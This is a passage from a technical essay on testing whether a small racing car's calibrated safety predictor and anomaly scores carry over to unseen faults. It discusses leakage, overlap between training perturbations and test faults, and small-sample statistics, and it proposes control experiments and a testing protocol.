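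However, the guarantee compares the operator only with someone who has the same predictions, so a constant forecast can satisfy it easily because nobody could make good decisions from a constant. It also applies to the exact ECE, not to an estimate from 15 bins. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, the car is safe in 75% of moments, and a forecaster returns 0.74 before every safe moment and 0.76 before every unsafe one. Both predictions fall in the same bin, so the estimated error is 0.005, while the exact error is 0.385. An operator with a threshold of 0.75 would get every decision wrong. Real predictors are unlikely to fail this way, but the example shows that a low binned error does not guarantee good decisions.

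Calibration can be evidence of transfer if it holds under each fault separately, as in the invariance result of Wald and colleagues. But they note that a predictor that always gives the same probability can be perfectly calibrated in a single environment, so the faults need to differ in their safe shares. No constant prediction could be well calibrated on drives with safe shares of 10%, 50% and 90%, so low errors on all three would be much stronger evidence than a low average on the car's four faults. On those four faults, a constant prediction of 0.567, chosen with hindsight, would keep every error at or below 0.141, while the full method's error in darkness was 0.165.

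## How shared structure and leakage can imitate transfer

A predictor can be well calibrated on several faults with very different safe shares and still fail on the next one. The test faults may share structure with the training anomalies that other faults lack, or information about the test faults may have leaked into the training, tuning or design of the method.

Leakage is common in other fields that use machine learning. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected 20 reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 329 papers. They define leakage as any spurious relation between a model's inputs and its target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data, so the term includes some shared structure. They also re-examined studies of civil war prediction in which complex models had seemed to beat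 logistic regression. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantively better. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Similarly, the published description of the car study rules out some routes to a false positive, but ruling out others would take the recordings, the code or new drives.

### A different day on the track

Mao and colleagues do not say when they recorded the faulty drives relative to the nominal ones. Suppose they recorded the faulty drives a month later, after someone had bumped the camera or moved a table beside the track. The images would be slightly unfamiliar in every faulty drive, whatever the fault. The perception score is sensitive to such differences because its whole range covers only two nominal standard deviations. With the earlier illustrative values, a nominal error of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002, if the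 bumped camera adds 0.003 to the error, the score is 0.75 before the fault has any effect.

This could explain part of the detection AUROC of about 0.81 under steering bias and latency, where individual images look normal. It could also lower the calibration error. If the bump also makes the safety predictor less reliable, a higher temperature is correct, but the calibrator is then responding to the bump rather than the fault.

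The remedy is to record nominal drives in the same session as the faulty ones, in random order, because the battery drains and the daylight changes. Some of the nominal drives should include a sham fault, which reproduces everything about the fault except its intended effect. For steering bias, the noise-adding software runs with the noise set to zero. For a blur applied in software, the blurring routine runs but returns the image unchanged. A sham also exposes side effects, such as a small delay in every "blur" drive because the routine slows the processor. If the raw reconstruction error is 0.016 with the fault and 0.014 with the sham, against 0.010 in the old nominal drives, only a third of the increase comes from the fault. The comparison should use raw errors because the fault and the sham would both get a clipped score of 1.

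The existing drives are enough for a partial check. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao label each test image by whether the classifier gets it wrong, not by whether it comes from an unfamiliar source. For the car, the equivalent is to check whether the perception score is higher when the safety predictor is wrong than at other moments of the same drive. A bumped camera that raises the score equally throughout a drive can't produce this difference. The test would be weak for brief errors because the score averages over 100 frames.

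The best score can also differ between the two ways of labelling. Averly and Chao found that the best methods for detecting new kinds of object were not always the best for detecting errors on altered images of familiar objects. For detecting those errors, the classifier's highest class probability often beat more advanced scores.

### Detail and missing features

An anomaly score may depend on how much detail an image contains instead of how unfamiliar it is. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) studied networks that estimate how probable an image is. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one such network gave pictures of house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10 photographs. Using low probability as an anomaly score therefore gave an AUROC of 0.083, far below the 0.5 expected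 from guessing.

The cause seemed to be simplicity. When Serrà and colleagues turned random noise into coarser and coarser blocks, the estimated probability rose at each step. Across their datasets, the size of the compressed image file had a correlation with log-probability below −0.9, so file size alone would have detected anomalies about as well as the network. They corrected for this by subtracting the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per pixel value, from the network's measure of surprise:

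$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Here $\log_2 p(x)$ is also per pixel value. The correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950, but with another network, the AUROC for one collection of varied photographs fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

Later researchers confirmed the effect but disagreed about the explanation. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the effect to inaccurate probability estimates.

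The car's perception score is a reconstruction error, not a probability, but it can have the same bias. In *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders on images of jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions. Jets from top quarks produce more complex images than ordinary jets. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets detected top jets with an AUROC of about 0.9. One trained on top jets still reconstructed ordinary jets better, so its AUROC for detecting them was below 0.4. Brightening the dim pixels raised this to about 0.7, but counting the non-zero pixels worked at least as well.

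On the car, a complexity bias would probably make blur and darkness harder to detect, because both remove detail and simple images are easier to reconstruct. The perception score still detected both faults, which is some evidence that it responds to more than complexity. The steering and latency results are more doubtful. A car that has drifted may face chairs and cables instead of plain floor, and an autoencoder may reconstruct such clutter badly even when it is familiar. The transfer is still real if clutter makes the safety predictor less reliable in any hall, but if that link holds only in this hall, the results will not carry over to others.

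Mao and colleagues compared their scores with the predictor's confidence and entropy, its dropout uncertainty and the size of its internal features, but not with a plain image statistic. They could replace the perception score with the compressed file size or average brightness, refit the calibrator and see whether the calibration error rises. They could also swap the roles of nominal and anomalous data, as Finke and colleagues did, by training an autoencoder on drives with steering bias and checking whether nominal images get high scores.

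Missing features are another property that many anomalies share. Dietterich and Guyer argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022) that scores from image classifiers mostly detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. In one of their networks, images of familiar objects activated about ten internal features above a given level, compared with six for new objects. In another test, a classifier's highest raw output separated familiar objects from new ones with an AUROC of 0.67. Blurring the familiar objects lowered the AUROC to 0.54, which means the score could hardly separate them from new objects.

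Their evidence concerns classifiers, but the idea suggests a gap in the car's tests. Darkness, blur and several of the training perturbations all remove features the network learned to detect. Other faults add something misleading and leave those features in place, such as a strip of tape that looks like the edge of the track. The autoencoder may reconstruct the tape well while the controller steers along it. Good results on faults that remove features are therefore weak evidence about faults that add them, so the test set should contain both.

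### Near-copies

Leakage also occurs when nearly the same data appear in the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but had images of the same patients in both sets. The standard remedy is to keep all data from one source in the same set.

Mao and colleagues split their nominal data by whole drives and recorded the test faults on separate drives, so near-copies can't explain the main result. Two smaller points remain open. They ran five-fold cross-validation on nominal calibration data from only four drives, so at least one drive must have been split across folds. They also don't say which nominal drives they edited to make the perturbed recordings. If they edited training drives, the predictor had learned from the original frames and might do unusually well on the edited ones. The fitted weights would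 then be too small for real faults, which would make the method look worse.

### Different names, similar effects

Mao and colleagues write that their calibrator did not train on the same families of corruption as the tests. Whether this is true depends on how one groups the corruptions. ImageNet-C, the collection that inspired their visual perturbations, puts brightness in the same group as fog and frost, and contrast in the same group as pixelation and JPEG compression. The researchers left out brightness and contrast but trained on the other four. Grouping by effect reveals more possible overlaps:

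| Training perturbation | Similar test fault | Possible shared effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Darkness | Less contrast |
| Colour jitter | Darkness | Changed brightness, if the jitter includes it |
| Pixelation, JPEG compression | Blur | Less fine detail |
| Action offset, if in time | Latency | Commands out of step with the images |
| Action offset, if in value | Steering bias | Shifted commands |

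The paper doesn't define the action offset or the colour jitter. In common image software, a function called colour jitter can change brightness and contrast as well as colour.

Such similarities can make a large difference to test results. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained image classifiers on altered photographs and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training images contained. Training with geometric changes such as shifts helped considerably, but training with colour changes did not. The training procedure sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of an image, which looks much like motion blur.

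To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained without these alterations. For any alteration $a$, let $f(a)$ be the average change it makes to the network's internal features, and let $\bar f_c$ be the average change that a test corruption $c$ makes. The distance from the training set $A$ to the corruption is

$$d(A,c) = \min_{a \in A}\,\lVert f(a)-\bar f_c \rVert$$

The formula uses the nearest training alteration because a network can benefit even if only a small share of its training examples are similar. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and test error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, so this distance may be a poor guide for the car's darkness fault.

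Mintun and colleagues then built a second test set from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary classifier. One training method, AugMix, reduced the error by 8.9 percentage points on the original set and 5.3 on the new one. Another, Patch Gaussian, reduced it by 8.8 points on the original set but only 1.1 on the new one. Some of the benefit carried over to dissimilar corruptions, but the results on the original set didn't show how much would.

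The remedy is to hold out whole families of anomalies, grouped by effect. Before testing on darkness, Mao and colleagues would leave out fog and colour jitter as well as brightness and contrast. Before testing on blur, they would leave out pixelation and JPEG compression. They could do this with their existing recordings because only the calibrator's two weights need refitting. The results might not change much, since two weights leave little room to learn a response specific to fog. If they did change, the likely reason would be the similarity between fog and darkness.

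The averaging over nine images raises a similar concern. Eight of the images have altered contrast, which could help the method in darkness in particular. The published results don't fit this explanation well, because averaging without anomaly scores helped more under steering bias, where its error was 38% below that of the fixed temperature, than in darkness, where it was 17% below.

### Distance from the training anomalies

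A category withheld from training can also closely resemble the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests of models that predict the properties of materials. Each test withheld a category, such as all materials containing a given chemical element. The models did well in most tests, and even simple decision trees explained over 95% of the variation in energy for 68% of the withheld elements in one database. But most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. For example, withholding all cubic crystals leaves crystals in the training data that are only slight distortions of cubic ones.

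The models did much worse on a few elements, including hydrogen and oxygen. One model consistently overestimated the energies of their compounds, but its predictions still had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values. A safety predictor could fail in the same way on a distant fault, ranking the moments fairly well but giving them the wrong probabilities.

Researchers should therefore plot AUROC and calibration error for each fault against its distance from the training anomalies. A flat line over a wide range of distances is much better evidence of transfer than a good average. Detection and calibration may follow different patterns. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) arranges new categories in steps of increasing distance from the familiar ones, and describes how a classifier tends to mistake the most similar new categories for familiar ones. So a mild new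 fault may be harder to detect than a strange one, even if its risk is easier to predict.

For the car, it would help to measure each fault's distance from the training perturbations in two ways, one comparing the images and commands and the other comparing only the three scores that the calibrator receives. If transfer works through sufficiency, a fault with unfamiliar images but familiar scores should still have a low calibration error. If the error is low only for faults whose images resemble the training perturbations, similarity is the better explanation.

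### Descriptors that suit the test faults

Information about the test can leak into a score through its design, even if no test recordings are used. Several of the 12 measurements in the dynamics score suit the faults that Mao and colleagues tested, although they call the measurements generic. When the camera feed freezes, the controller keeps receiving the same image and is likely to repeat its command, so the longest stretch of constant steering gets longer. A processing delay should increase the measured lag between steering and image changes. Noise in the steering commands should raise the measures of jerk, reversals and rapid jitter.

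An engineer might choose the same measurements without any particular fault in mind, and the paper doesn't say how the researchers chose them. Any advantage from the choice was small, because the dynamics score barely detected latency and hardly affected calibration. The perception score is a standard reconstruction error that researchers had used for driving long before this study.

Leakage through design is a bigger concern when a method depends on a specialised score. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues tested recent anomaly detectors on five types of change. The detectors were good at finding new classes of object, the usual target of such research, but inconsistent on the other types. To rule out such leakage, one group can finalise the scores, and a second group can then choose the faults without telling the first what they are.

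### Choosing a version on the test faults

Researchers who try several versions of a method and keep the one that does best on the test faults have tuned it on those faults. Suppose ten versions are equally good and chance variation in the test error has a standard deviation of 0.01. The one with the lowest test error will, on average, look about 0.015 better than it is.

The effect is larger when the choice affects which features a score uses. When Li and colleagues chose features using the test anomalies, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. They did this to measure how much knowing the anomalies in advance helps. A researcher who compares feature sets on the test anomalies gets some of the same benefit without intending to.

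Mao and colleagues fitted both weights without any recordings of real faults, which rules out the most direct form of leakage. But leakage could still enter through settings that the fitting procedure did not choose, including the 100-frame window, the clipping point and the formula that combines the scores. They tested four values of one minor setting, a constant that stabilises the Mahalanobis distance, and the mean calibration error changed by less than 0.0002. The choice of formula mattered much more. Without the averaging over altered images, the temperature formula had a mean error of 0.142 on the test faults, while an alternative called "shrinkage" had 0.174. The 0.032 difference is nearly half of the full method's lead over the best baseline. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers chose the formula before or after seeing these results.

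Mintun and colleagues recommend using separate sets of corruptions for training, for choosing between versions and for the final test, and making the last two sets unlike each other. For the car, the second set could be a few real faults, such as a dirty lens and a loose wheel, that never count towards the reported result. Writing the choices down in advance also helps. Kapoor and Narayanan propose an information sheet on which researchers explain why each type of leakage is absent. Feng and colleagues, who studied language models, went further and searched the training data for the withheld failures.

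### Scores that fail together

Several scores that all respond to a new fault may seem to confirm one another, but they may share the same weakness. Suppose two detectors each miss a share $m$ of dangerous moments, and $r$ is the correlation between their misses. They both miss the same moment with probability

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

With $m = 0.2$, the probability that both detectors miss is 4% if the misses are independent, 12% if $r = 0.5$, and 20% if the detectors always fail together, in which case the second detector adds nothing.

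High correlations are likely when scores come from the same network. Li and colleagues point out that a feature-based score and a confidence-based score will both miss a new object that has the same features as a familiar one, because a classifier computes its confidence from its internal features. Dietterich and Guyer compared three scores that use the classifier's outputs in different ways and got AUROCs of 0.883, 0.878 and 0.868 on the same task. They argue that such scores all measure familiarity, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

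The car's two scores also depend on the same camera. Five of the 12 measurements in the dynamics score use the autoencoder's compressed images, and the autoencoder also supplies the perception score. The other seven use the steering commands, which the controller computes from the same camera's images. If the camera gives a normal-looking but wrong view, both scores and the safety predictor can fail at once. The scores can also agree because both respond to danger that is already present.

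Mao and colleagues report results for each score separately and for both together, and these show that the second score adds little on average. They do not report how often both scores are low when the safety predictor is wrong. Calculating this for each fault would show whether the second score catches any failures that the first one misses. A separate source, such as a wheel-speed sensor, would be a better candidate for independent confirmation. Combining scores can still help when they have different weaknesses. Guille-Escuret and colleagues got more consistent detection across their five types of change by modelling several existing scores together.

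### Four faults, not twenty results

Mao and colleagues tested their improvements with 20 paired comparisons and reported p-values below 0.0001 against the fixed temperature and density-aware calibration. The 20 pairs come from testing four faults on each of five splits of the nominal calibration data. Every split uses the same faulty drives, so the five results for one fault nearly repeat each other and are not independent evidence about new faults.

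The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which depends on the signs and the order of the differences. If one method wins all $n$ independent comparisons, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

The smallest p-value this test can give is about two in a million for 20 pairs, but 0.125 for four. Even a perfect record on four faults therefore can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, which requires at least six. A paired t-test on the four published differences from density-aware calibration gives a p-value of about 0.02, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed across faults, and four values are too few to check this.

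More drives with the same faults would not solve the problem. Suppose a study tests $m$ families with $n$ drives each. If the true error varies between families with standard deviation $\tau$, and between drives of the same family with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}$$

Adding drives within each family reduces only the second term. With $\tau = \sigma = 0.04$, four families and nine drives each, the standard error is 0.021. Doubling the drives per family leaves it at 0.021 after rounding, while doubling the number of families reduces it to 0.015. In the car study, the full method's error had a standard deviation of 0.038 across the four faults but only 0.003 across the calibration splits. Differences between faults are therefore the main source of uncertainty about the next fault.

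The sample size for a claim about unseen anomalies is the number of anomaly families. The same is true of image corruptions. Mintun and colleagues note that ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, however many images it contains.

A simple calculation shows how much a perfect record on $m$ families can establish. If a share $q$ of all families would make the predictor fail, the chance that $m$ randomly drawn families all pass is $(1-q)^m$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the share that would fail:

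$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

| Families tested, all passing | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

With four families, the predictor could still fail on about half of all other families and be consistent with the results. The first row applies if darkness and blur count as one family of image faults, and steering bias and latency count as one family of control faults.

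The researchers must also define a pass before the test. If a pass means a lower calibration error than the best baseline, the car's method passed on all four faults. If a pass means an error of at most 0.10, the method passed on blur and steering bias but failed on darkness and latency, and the upper bound rises to 90%. A constant forecast can meet either criterion on some faults, so the definition should also require the predictor to rank moments by risk.

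The calculation assumes random sampling, but Mao and colleagues chose their two control faults because they consider them the dominant failures of low-cost robots. That is sensible for a first test, but it provides little evidence about rarer faults. A later study could list possible fault families from repair records and incident reports, group them by effect and draw the test faults at random. The bound would then apply to the families on the list, but not to faults missing from it.

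## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

The racing car's results fit at least four explanations. Sufficiency may hold, meaning that moments with equal predictions and scores are about equally risky whatever the fault. The faults may have a common effect, so that the scores work only after the car has drifted into an unfamiliar view. The calibrator may lower its confidence in general, so that the scores add nothing. Or the results may come from leakage or shared structure, such as a bumped camera or a training perturbation that resembles a test fault. Several explanations can be true at once, and a common effect is one way for sufficiency to arise. An experiment can separate them if it changes one thing, keeps the rest fixed, and has a different expected result under each explanation.

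### Shuffling the scores

The easiest test is to give each moment the anomaly scores from another moment, refit the calibrator and check whether it gets worse. This keeps the predictions, the outcomes and the overall spread of the scores the same, but the scores no longer match the moments they're assigned to. If the calibrator does as well with the shuffled scores as with the real ones, it wasn't using the information in the scores.

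Language researchers use similar controls for probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal features. A probe can succeed because the features contain the property or because it has memorised an answer for each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for memorisation by giving every word a random but fixed part of speech, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A linear probe was right on 97.2% of words in the real task and 71.2% in the control. A larger probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence that the features contain the property.

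*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such random labels create an unrealistic task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has only one label in the control, where the best model just memorises each word's label. Shuffling the car's scores avoids this problem because the outcomes stay real.

Shuffling the labels can also preserve part of their structure, to test whether that part is enough for a probe to succeed. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to tell which moments in a language model's written reasoning contain enough information to produce the right answer. Early moments do so more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position alone. To test this, they trained control probes on labels shuffled among moments at the same position,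 so that only position still predicted the label. For one model, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836, and the controls 0.552. On tasks absent from training, the figures were 0.663 and 0.518, so position explained little of the transfer.

For the car, the equivalent test shuffles the scores within each fault. If performance holds under this shuffle but drops when scores are shuffled between faults, the scores show which drives are abnormal but not which moments are risky.

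The comparison between real and shuffled perception scores should use the Brier score or log loss, because ECE can be zero for both. Suppose the predictor returns 0.95 throughout a fault. Half of the moments have a perception score of 0, and 88% of them turn out safe. The other half have a score of 1, and 67% turn out safe. With the real scores, a calibrator can return 0.88 and 0.67, which gives an ECE of zero. With shuffled scores, the best it can do is return 0.775 every time, which also gives an ECE of zero. But the Brier score rises from 0.163 to 0.174, and the AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.5.

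The shuffled version also needs a fair chance to lower its confidence. Mao and colleagues fit the base temperatures on nominal drives alone, so a moment that happened to receive two scores of 0 would keep its nominal confidence. A constant $a$, fitted in both the real and the shuffled version, removes this handicap:

$$T = T_k \exp(a + w_\rho\,\rho + w_\delta\,\delta)$$

The rest of the procedure should be identical, as in the shuffled-label control of *What Would Falsify It?* (2026). A useful precaution from *ReplayLens* (2026) is to freeze the refitted model before anyone opens the test labels.

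Neighbouring frames have nearly the same scores, so shuffling single frames would make chance results look less variable than they are. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels instead. On the car, researchers could cut drives with the same fault to equal length, then swap the complete score series between them. The five latency drives allow only 120 arrangements, so the test would be weak for that fault.

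Shuffling doesn't show what the scores respond to. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) examines that question for networks pretrained on brain recordings, using a separate control for each rival explanation. In one test of dementia diagnosis, a network with random weights had an AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.570 for the pretrained network, so pretraining can't explain the pretrained network's performance. The networks' features could also be used to identify which of two datasets a recording came from, with an AUROC of 1.000.

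Both checks would work on the car. If an autoencoder with random weights gave an equally useful perception score, the score's usefulness would not depend on what the network had learned about normal driving. Comparing the scores of healthy drives from different days would show the differences between recording sessions described earlier.

### Matching moments from different faults

Sufficiency is a claim about the data, so researchers can test it without the calibrator. They take moments from a new type of fault and match them to moments in the training pool with nearly the same calibrator inputs (prediction, perception score and dynamics score) at the same horizon. Then they compare how often the two groups turn out safe.

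Some moments will have no match, perhaps many if latency often produces combinations of scores that never occur in training. The comparison excludes these moments, so the researchers should report how many there are. They should also repeat the matching with unclipped scores. If moments with equal clipped scores differ in risk but moments with equal unclipped scores don't, clipping is causing the difference, and a higher limit might fix it.

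A regression uses all the moments instead of only the matched ones. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the averaged prediction, $c$ the fault and $j$ the drive:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{safe})}{\Pr(\text{unsafe})} = \alpha + z(\beta_0+\beta_1\rho+\beta_2\delta) + \beta_3\rho + \beta_4\delta + \gamma_c + \theta_c\,\rho + u_j$$

The terms with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how risk depends on the prediction and the scores in the training pool, where $\gamma_c$ and $\theta_c$ are zero by definition. These terms are more flexible than the temperature formula, so errors in that formula aren't mistaken for differences between faults. The term $u_j$ allows for drives that are safer or riskier than others with the same fault.

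If sufficiency holds, $\gamma_c$ and $\theta_c$ should be close to zero for every new fault. If $\gamma_c$ is −0.5, a moment with a 70% chance of being safe in the training pool has only a 59% chance under the new fault. If $\theta_c$ is not zero, the same rise in the perception score corresponds to a different change in risk than it does in the training pool. A full analysis would add a matching term for the dynamics score. Without such interaction terms, a fault that is safer than expected at low scores and more dangerous at high ones could look average.

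If the predictor works on new anomalies because they have a common effect, the terms should be small once the car has drifted but not in the seconds before, so the researchers should fit the two periods separately. If it works because the new faults resemble the training perturbations, the terms should be small for similar faults and large for others. The explanation based on general loss of confidence implies nothing about the terms, because it concerns the calibrator, not the risk.

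### Setting a tolerance

A non-significant $\gamma_c$ doesn't establish sufficiency, because a small study will often miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, researchers instead choose the smallest difference that would matter, $\Delta$, and assume that the true difference is at least that large until the data rule it out (*What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, 2018).

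Experimenters can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference in safe shares lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Suppose the tolerance $\Delta$ is 0.10 and the matched groups differ by 0.03. With a standard error of 0.06, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.13. The difference is not significant, but the fault fails the test because a difference of 0.13 is still plausible. With a standard error of 0.03, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.08 and the fault passes.

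The tolerance $\Delta$ should depend on how the prediction will be used. An operator who can accept probabilities that are off by 0.10 can set $\Delta$ to 0.10, while one who runs the car close to people may need 0.02. The researchers have to choose $\Delta$ before they see the data, since almost any result passes with a wide enough tolerance.

The existing drives are too few for a tolerance of 0.10. If the safe share among matched moments varies between drives with a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval for five latency drives extends at least 0.11 to each side. Latency would then fail even if the observed difference were zero.

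### Crossing danger with novelty

A test that compares only normal driving with harmful faults can't separate a response to danger from a response to novelty. Researchers can vary the two independently, which gives four cells:

| | Racing car | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | Safe starting position, usual surroundings | Harmless English conversation |
| Familiar and dangerous | Risky starting position, usual surroundings | Harmful English conversation of a kind in the training data |
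| Unfamiliar and safe | Safe starting position, new posters beside the track | The harmless conversation in Swahili |
| Unfamiliar and dangerous | Risky starting position, the same posters | The harmful conversation in Swahili |

The risky starting positions can come from unsafe moments in the nominal drives. The car and its controller stay the same. The researchers first check that the posters don't affect the driving, then measure how much the predicted safety changes with the starting position and how much with the posters.

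With the illustrative settings from earlier, predictions of 0.95 in the safe position and 0.05 in the risky one are 0.76 apart after calibration in the usual surroundings. If the posters raise the perception score to 1, the gap shrinks to 0.34. This is appropriate if the posters make the predictor less reliable; otherwise it only makes the safe and risky positions harder to tell apart. A calibrator that lowers confidence regardless of surroundings would produce the smaller gap in both.

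Novelty alone is a weak guide to failure in robots. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five novelty detectors as failure monitors for a robot policy that succeeded in 40% of its attempts. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures and the share of successes classified correctly) ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. The detector that scored highest on unseen tasks (0.704) scored lowest on familiar ones (0.535), so a test on unseen tasks alone would have missed this weakness.

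### Varying the severity

The researchers can raise the severity of a single new fault step by step while keeping the track, the car and the frozen predictor the same. At each level, they compare the average predicted safety with the share of moments that turn out safe, to check whether the predicted risk follows the actual risk.

Experimenters should choose the anomaly levels by their effect, as with substitute anomalies for training, using pilot drives that don't count towards the result. For steering bias on the car, suitable levels might leave 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of moments safe.

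The predictions should stay close to those shares if sufficiency holds and the calibrator's formula is adequate, but near 0.5 if the calibrator only lowers confidence. The slope of predicted against actual safety summarises the result, with 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a constant one. The car's calibrator will probably be less accurate when actual safety is low, because it can't change a verdict and depends on the frozen predictor to detect the danger.

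### Before the car drifts

In an open-loop replay, the fault can't change where the car goes. An engineer takes a recording from a healthy car and adds the fault only to the signals it affects directly. Steering bias changes the commands but not the images, so the perception score stays the same and any warning has to come from the dynamics score. Blur changes the images immediately, so the perception score should rise. Mao and colleagues injected all their test faults in closed loop, so their results don't separate these direct effects from the effects of the car drifting. A replay tests only the scores, not the calibration, because the recorded outcomes are still those of the healthy car.

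Another experiment reproduces the drift without the fault. The overhead camera records where the faulty car went, so an engineer can place a healthy car at the same positions and angles, under the conditions of the nominal drives. If the drift caused the high scores, the two cars should have similar reconstruction errors. If the healthy car's errors are much lower, something else raised the scores, perhaps a difference between recording sessions.

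Closed-loop drives should begin normally, with the fault starting at a random time. A score that is already high before the fault starts can't be a response to it. The most informative moments come after the fault starts but before the car's position or angle leaves its normal range. If the scores improve the predictions during those moments, the common effect is not the whole explanation.

Warning time is the time between the alarm and the harmful event. The event has to be rarer than the study's "unsafe" label, which applies to almost half of normal driving. A wheel leaving the track would be suitable.

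How early an alarm must come depends on the fault. In replays by Haider and colleagues, the robot arm had to stop an average of 9.9 steps before the critical event when the box was near the edge of the table, and 20.2 steps before when the box was moving. With the moving box, stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 critical events, however early the alarm came. A score that compared single states with the training data gave a timely warning in 92% of the preventable cases with the box near the edge, but in only 10% with the heavy box, which looks normal until the arm tries to move it.

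Warning times also need to be reported with false-alarm rates, because a monitor that raises constant alarms will give early warning of every failure. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) compared monitors for an indoor robot using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. The paper's own monitor warned 1.21 seconds ahead on average and had an F1 score of 50.0% in a new building. Another warned 1.38 seconds ahead, but its F1 score was 27.2%.

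### More training families, then outside faults

Mao and colleagues could run another test without new drives, using the 11 training perturbations. They could refit the calibrator on random sets of one, two, four and eight perturbations, with the same total number of frames each time, and plot its error on the faults left out. If sufficiency holds, the error should level off at a low value for every fault after a few perturbations. If similarity explains the results, the error on a fault should drop mainly when a similar perturbation is added to the training set. If general loss of confidence explains them, the calibrator should do no better than a constant temperature fitted to the same sets.

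Another useful experiment is to train on one perturbation at a time and test on each of the others, which gives 110 pairs. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this with 25 reasoning tasks. For the same model as before, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. When they shuffled the type labels among the tasks 100,000 times, no shuffle produced a difference as large. On the car, if the predictor did well only between perturbations with similar effects, that would point to similarity as the explanation.

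After these tests, the developers freeze the predictor, the calibrator, the alarm threshold and the analysis code, and deposit a copy with a third party. Outsiders then choose the faults and keep them secret. They also add some sham faults and harmless changes, so the developers can't assume that every drive contains a dangerous fault. If the predictor fails and the developers change it, the next trial needs new fault families, because the old ones have become development data.

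### What each explanation predicts

| Experiment | Sufficiency | Common effect | General loss of confidence | Leakage or shared structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the scores and refit | Brier score gets worse | Brier score gets worse | No change | Usually gets worse |
| Match moments from different faults | Equal safe shares throughout | Equal only after the car drifts | No prediction | Equal only for faults like those in training |
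| Add harmless novelty | Confidence falls only as far as reliability does | Confidence may fall needlessly | Confidence is low with or without it | Confidence falls if the novelty resembles a training anomaly |
| Increase the severity | Predicted risk follows actual risk | Follows once the drift is visible | Predictions stay near 0.5 | Follows only for faults like those in training |
| Put a healthy car where the faulty one went | No prediction | Scores match the faulty car's | No prediction | Scores are lower if the session caused them |
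| Test only moments before the drift | Scores still help | Scores don't help with steering faults | Scores don't help | Scores may be high before the fault starts |
| Add training families | Error soon levels off at a low value | Levels off for faults that cause drift | No better than a constant temperature | Drops when a similar family enters |
| Let outsiders choose the faults | Performance holds | Holds for faults that cause visible drift | No better than a constant temperature | Performance drops |

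No single experiment separates all four explanations. Shuffling identifies a general loss of confidence but can't distinguish sufficiency from leakage, since leaked information may also reach the calibrator through the scores. The tests before the drift are the best way to identify a common effect, and faults chosen by outsiders are the best check for leakage.

### A protocol for the racing car

The order runs from cheap tests to expensive ones, so that a method can fail before anyone records hundreds of drives.

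1. On the existing training perturbations, compare the real calibrator with shuffled scores, a constant temperature fitted to the same data, and an autoencoder with random weights. Leave out one perturbation at a time for testing. Continue only if the real version has the lowest Brier score.
2. Choose between versions of the method on two real faults that will not count, such as a dirty lens and a loose wheel. Use the same drives to estimate how much results vary between drives and how long the car needs to stop.
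3. Write down the tolerance, the pass criteria and the analysis, then freeze and deposit everything.
4. Let outsiders list at least 30 fault families, grouped by effect, and draw ten at random. They set five severities for each in pilot drives with the predictor switched off.
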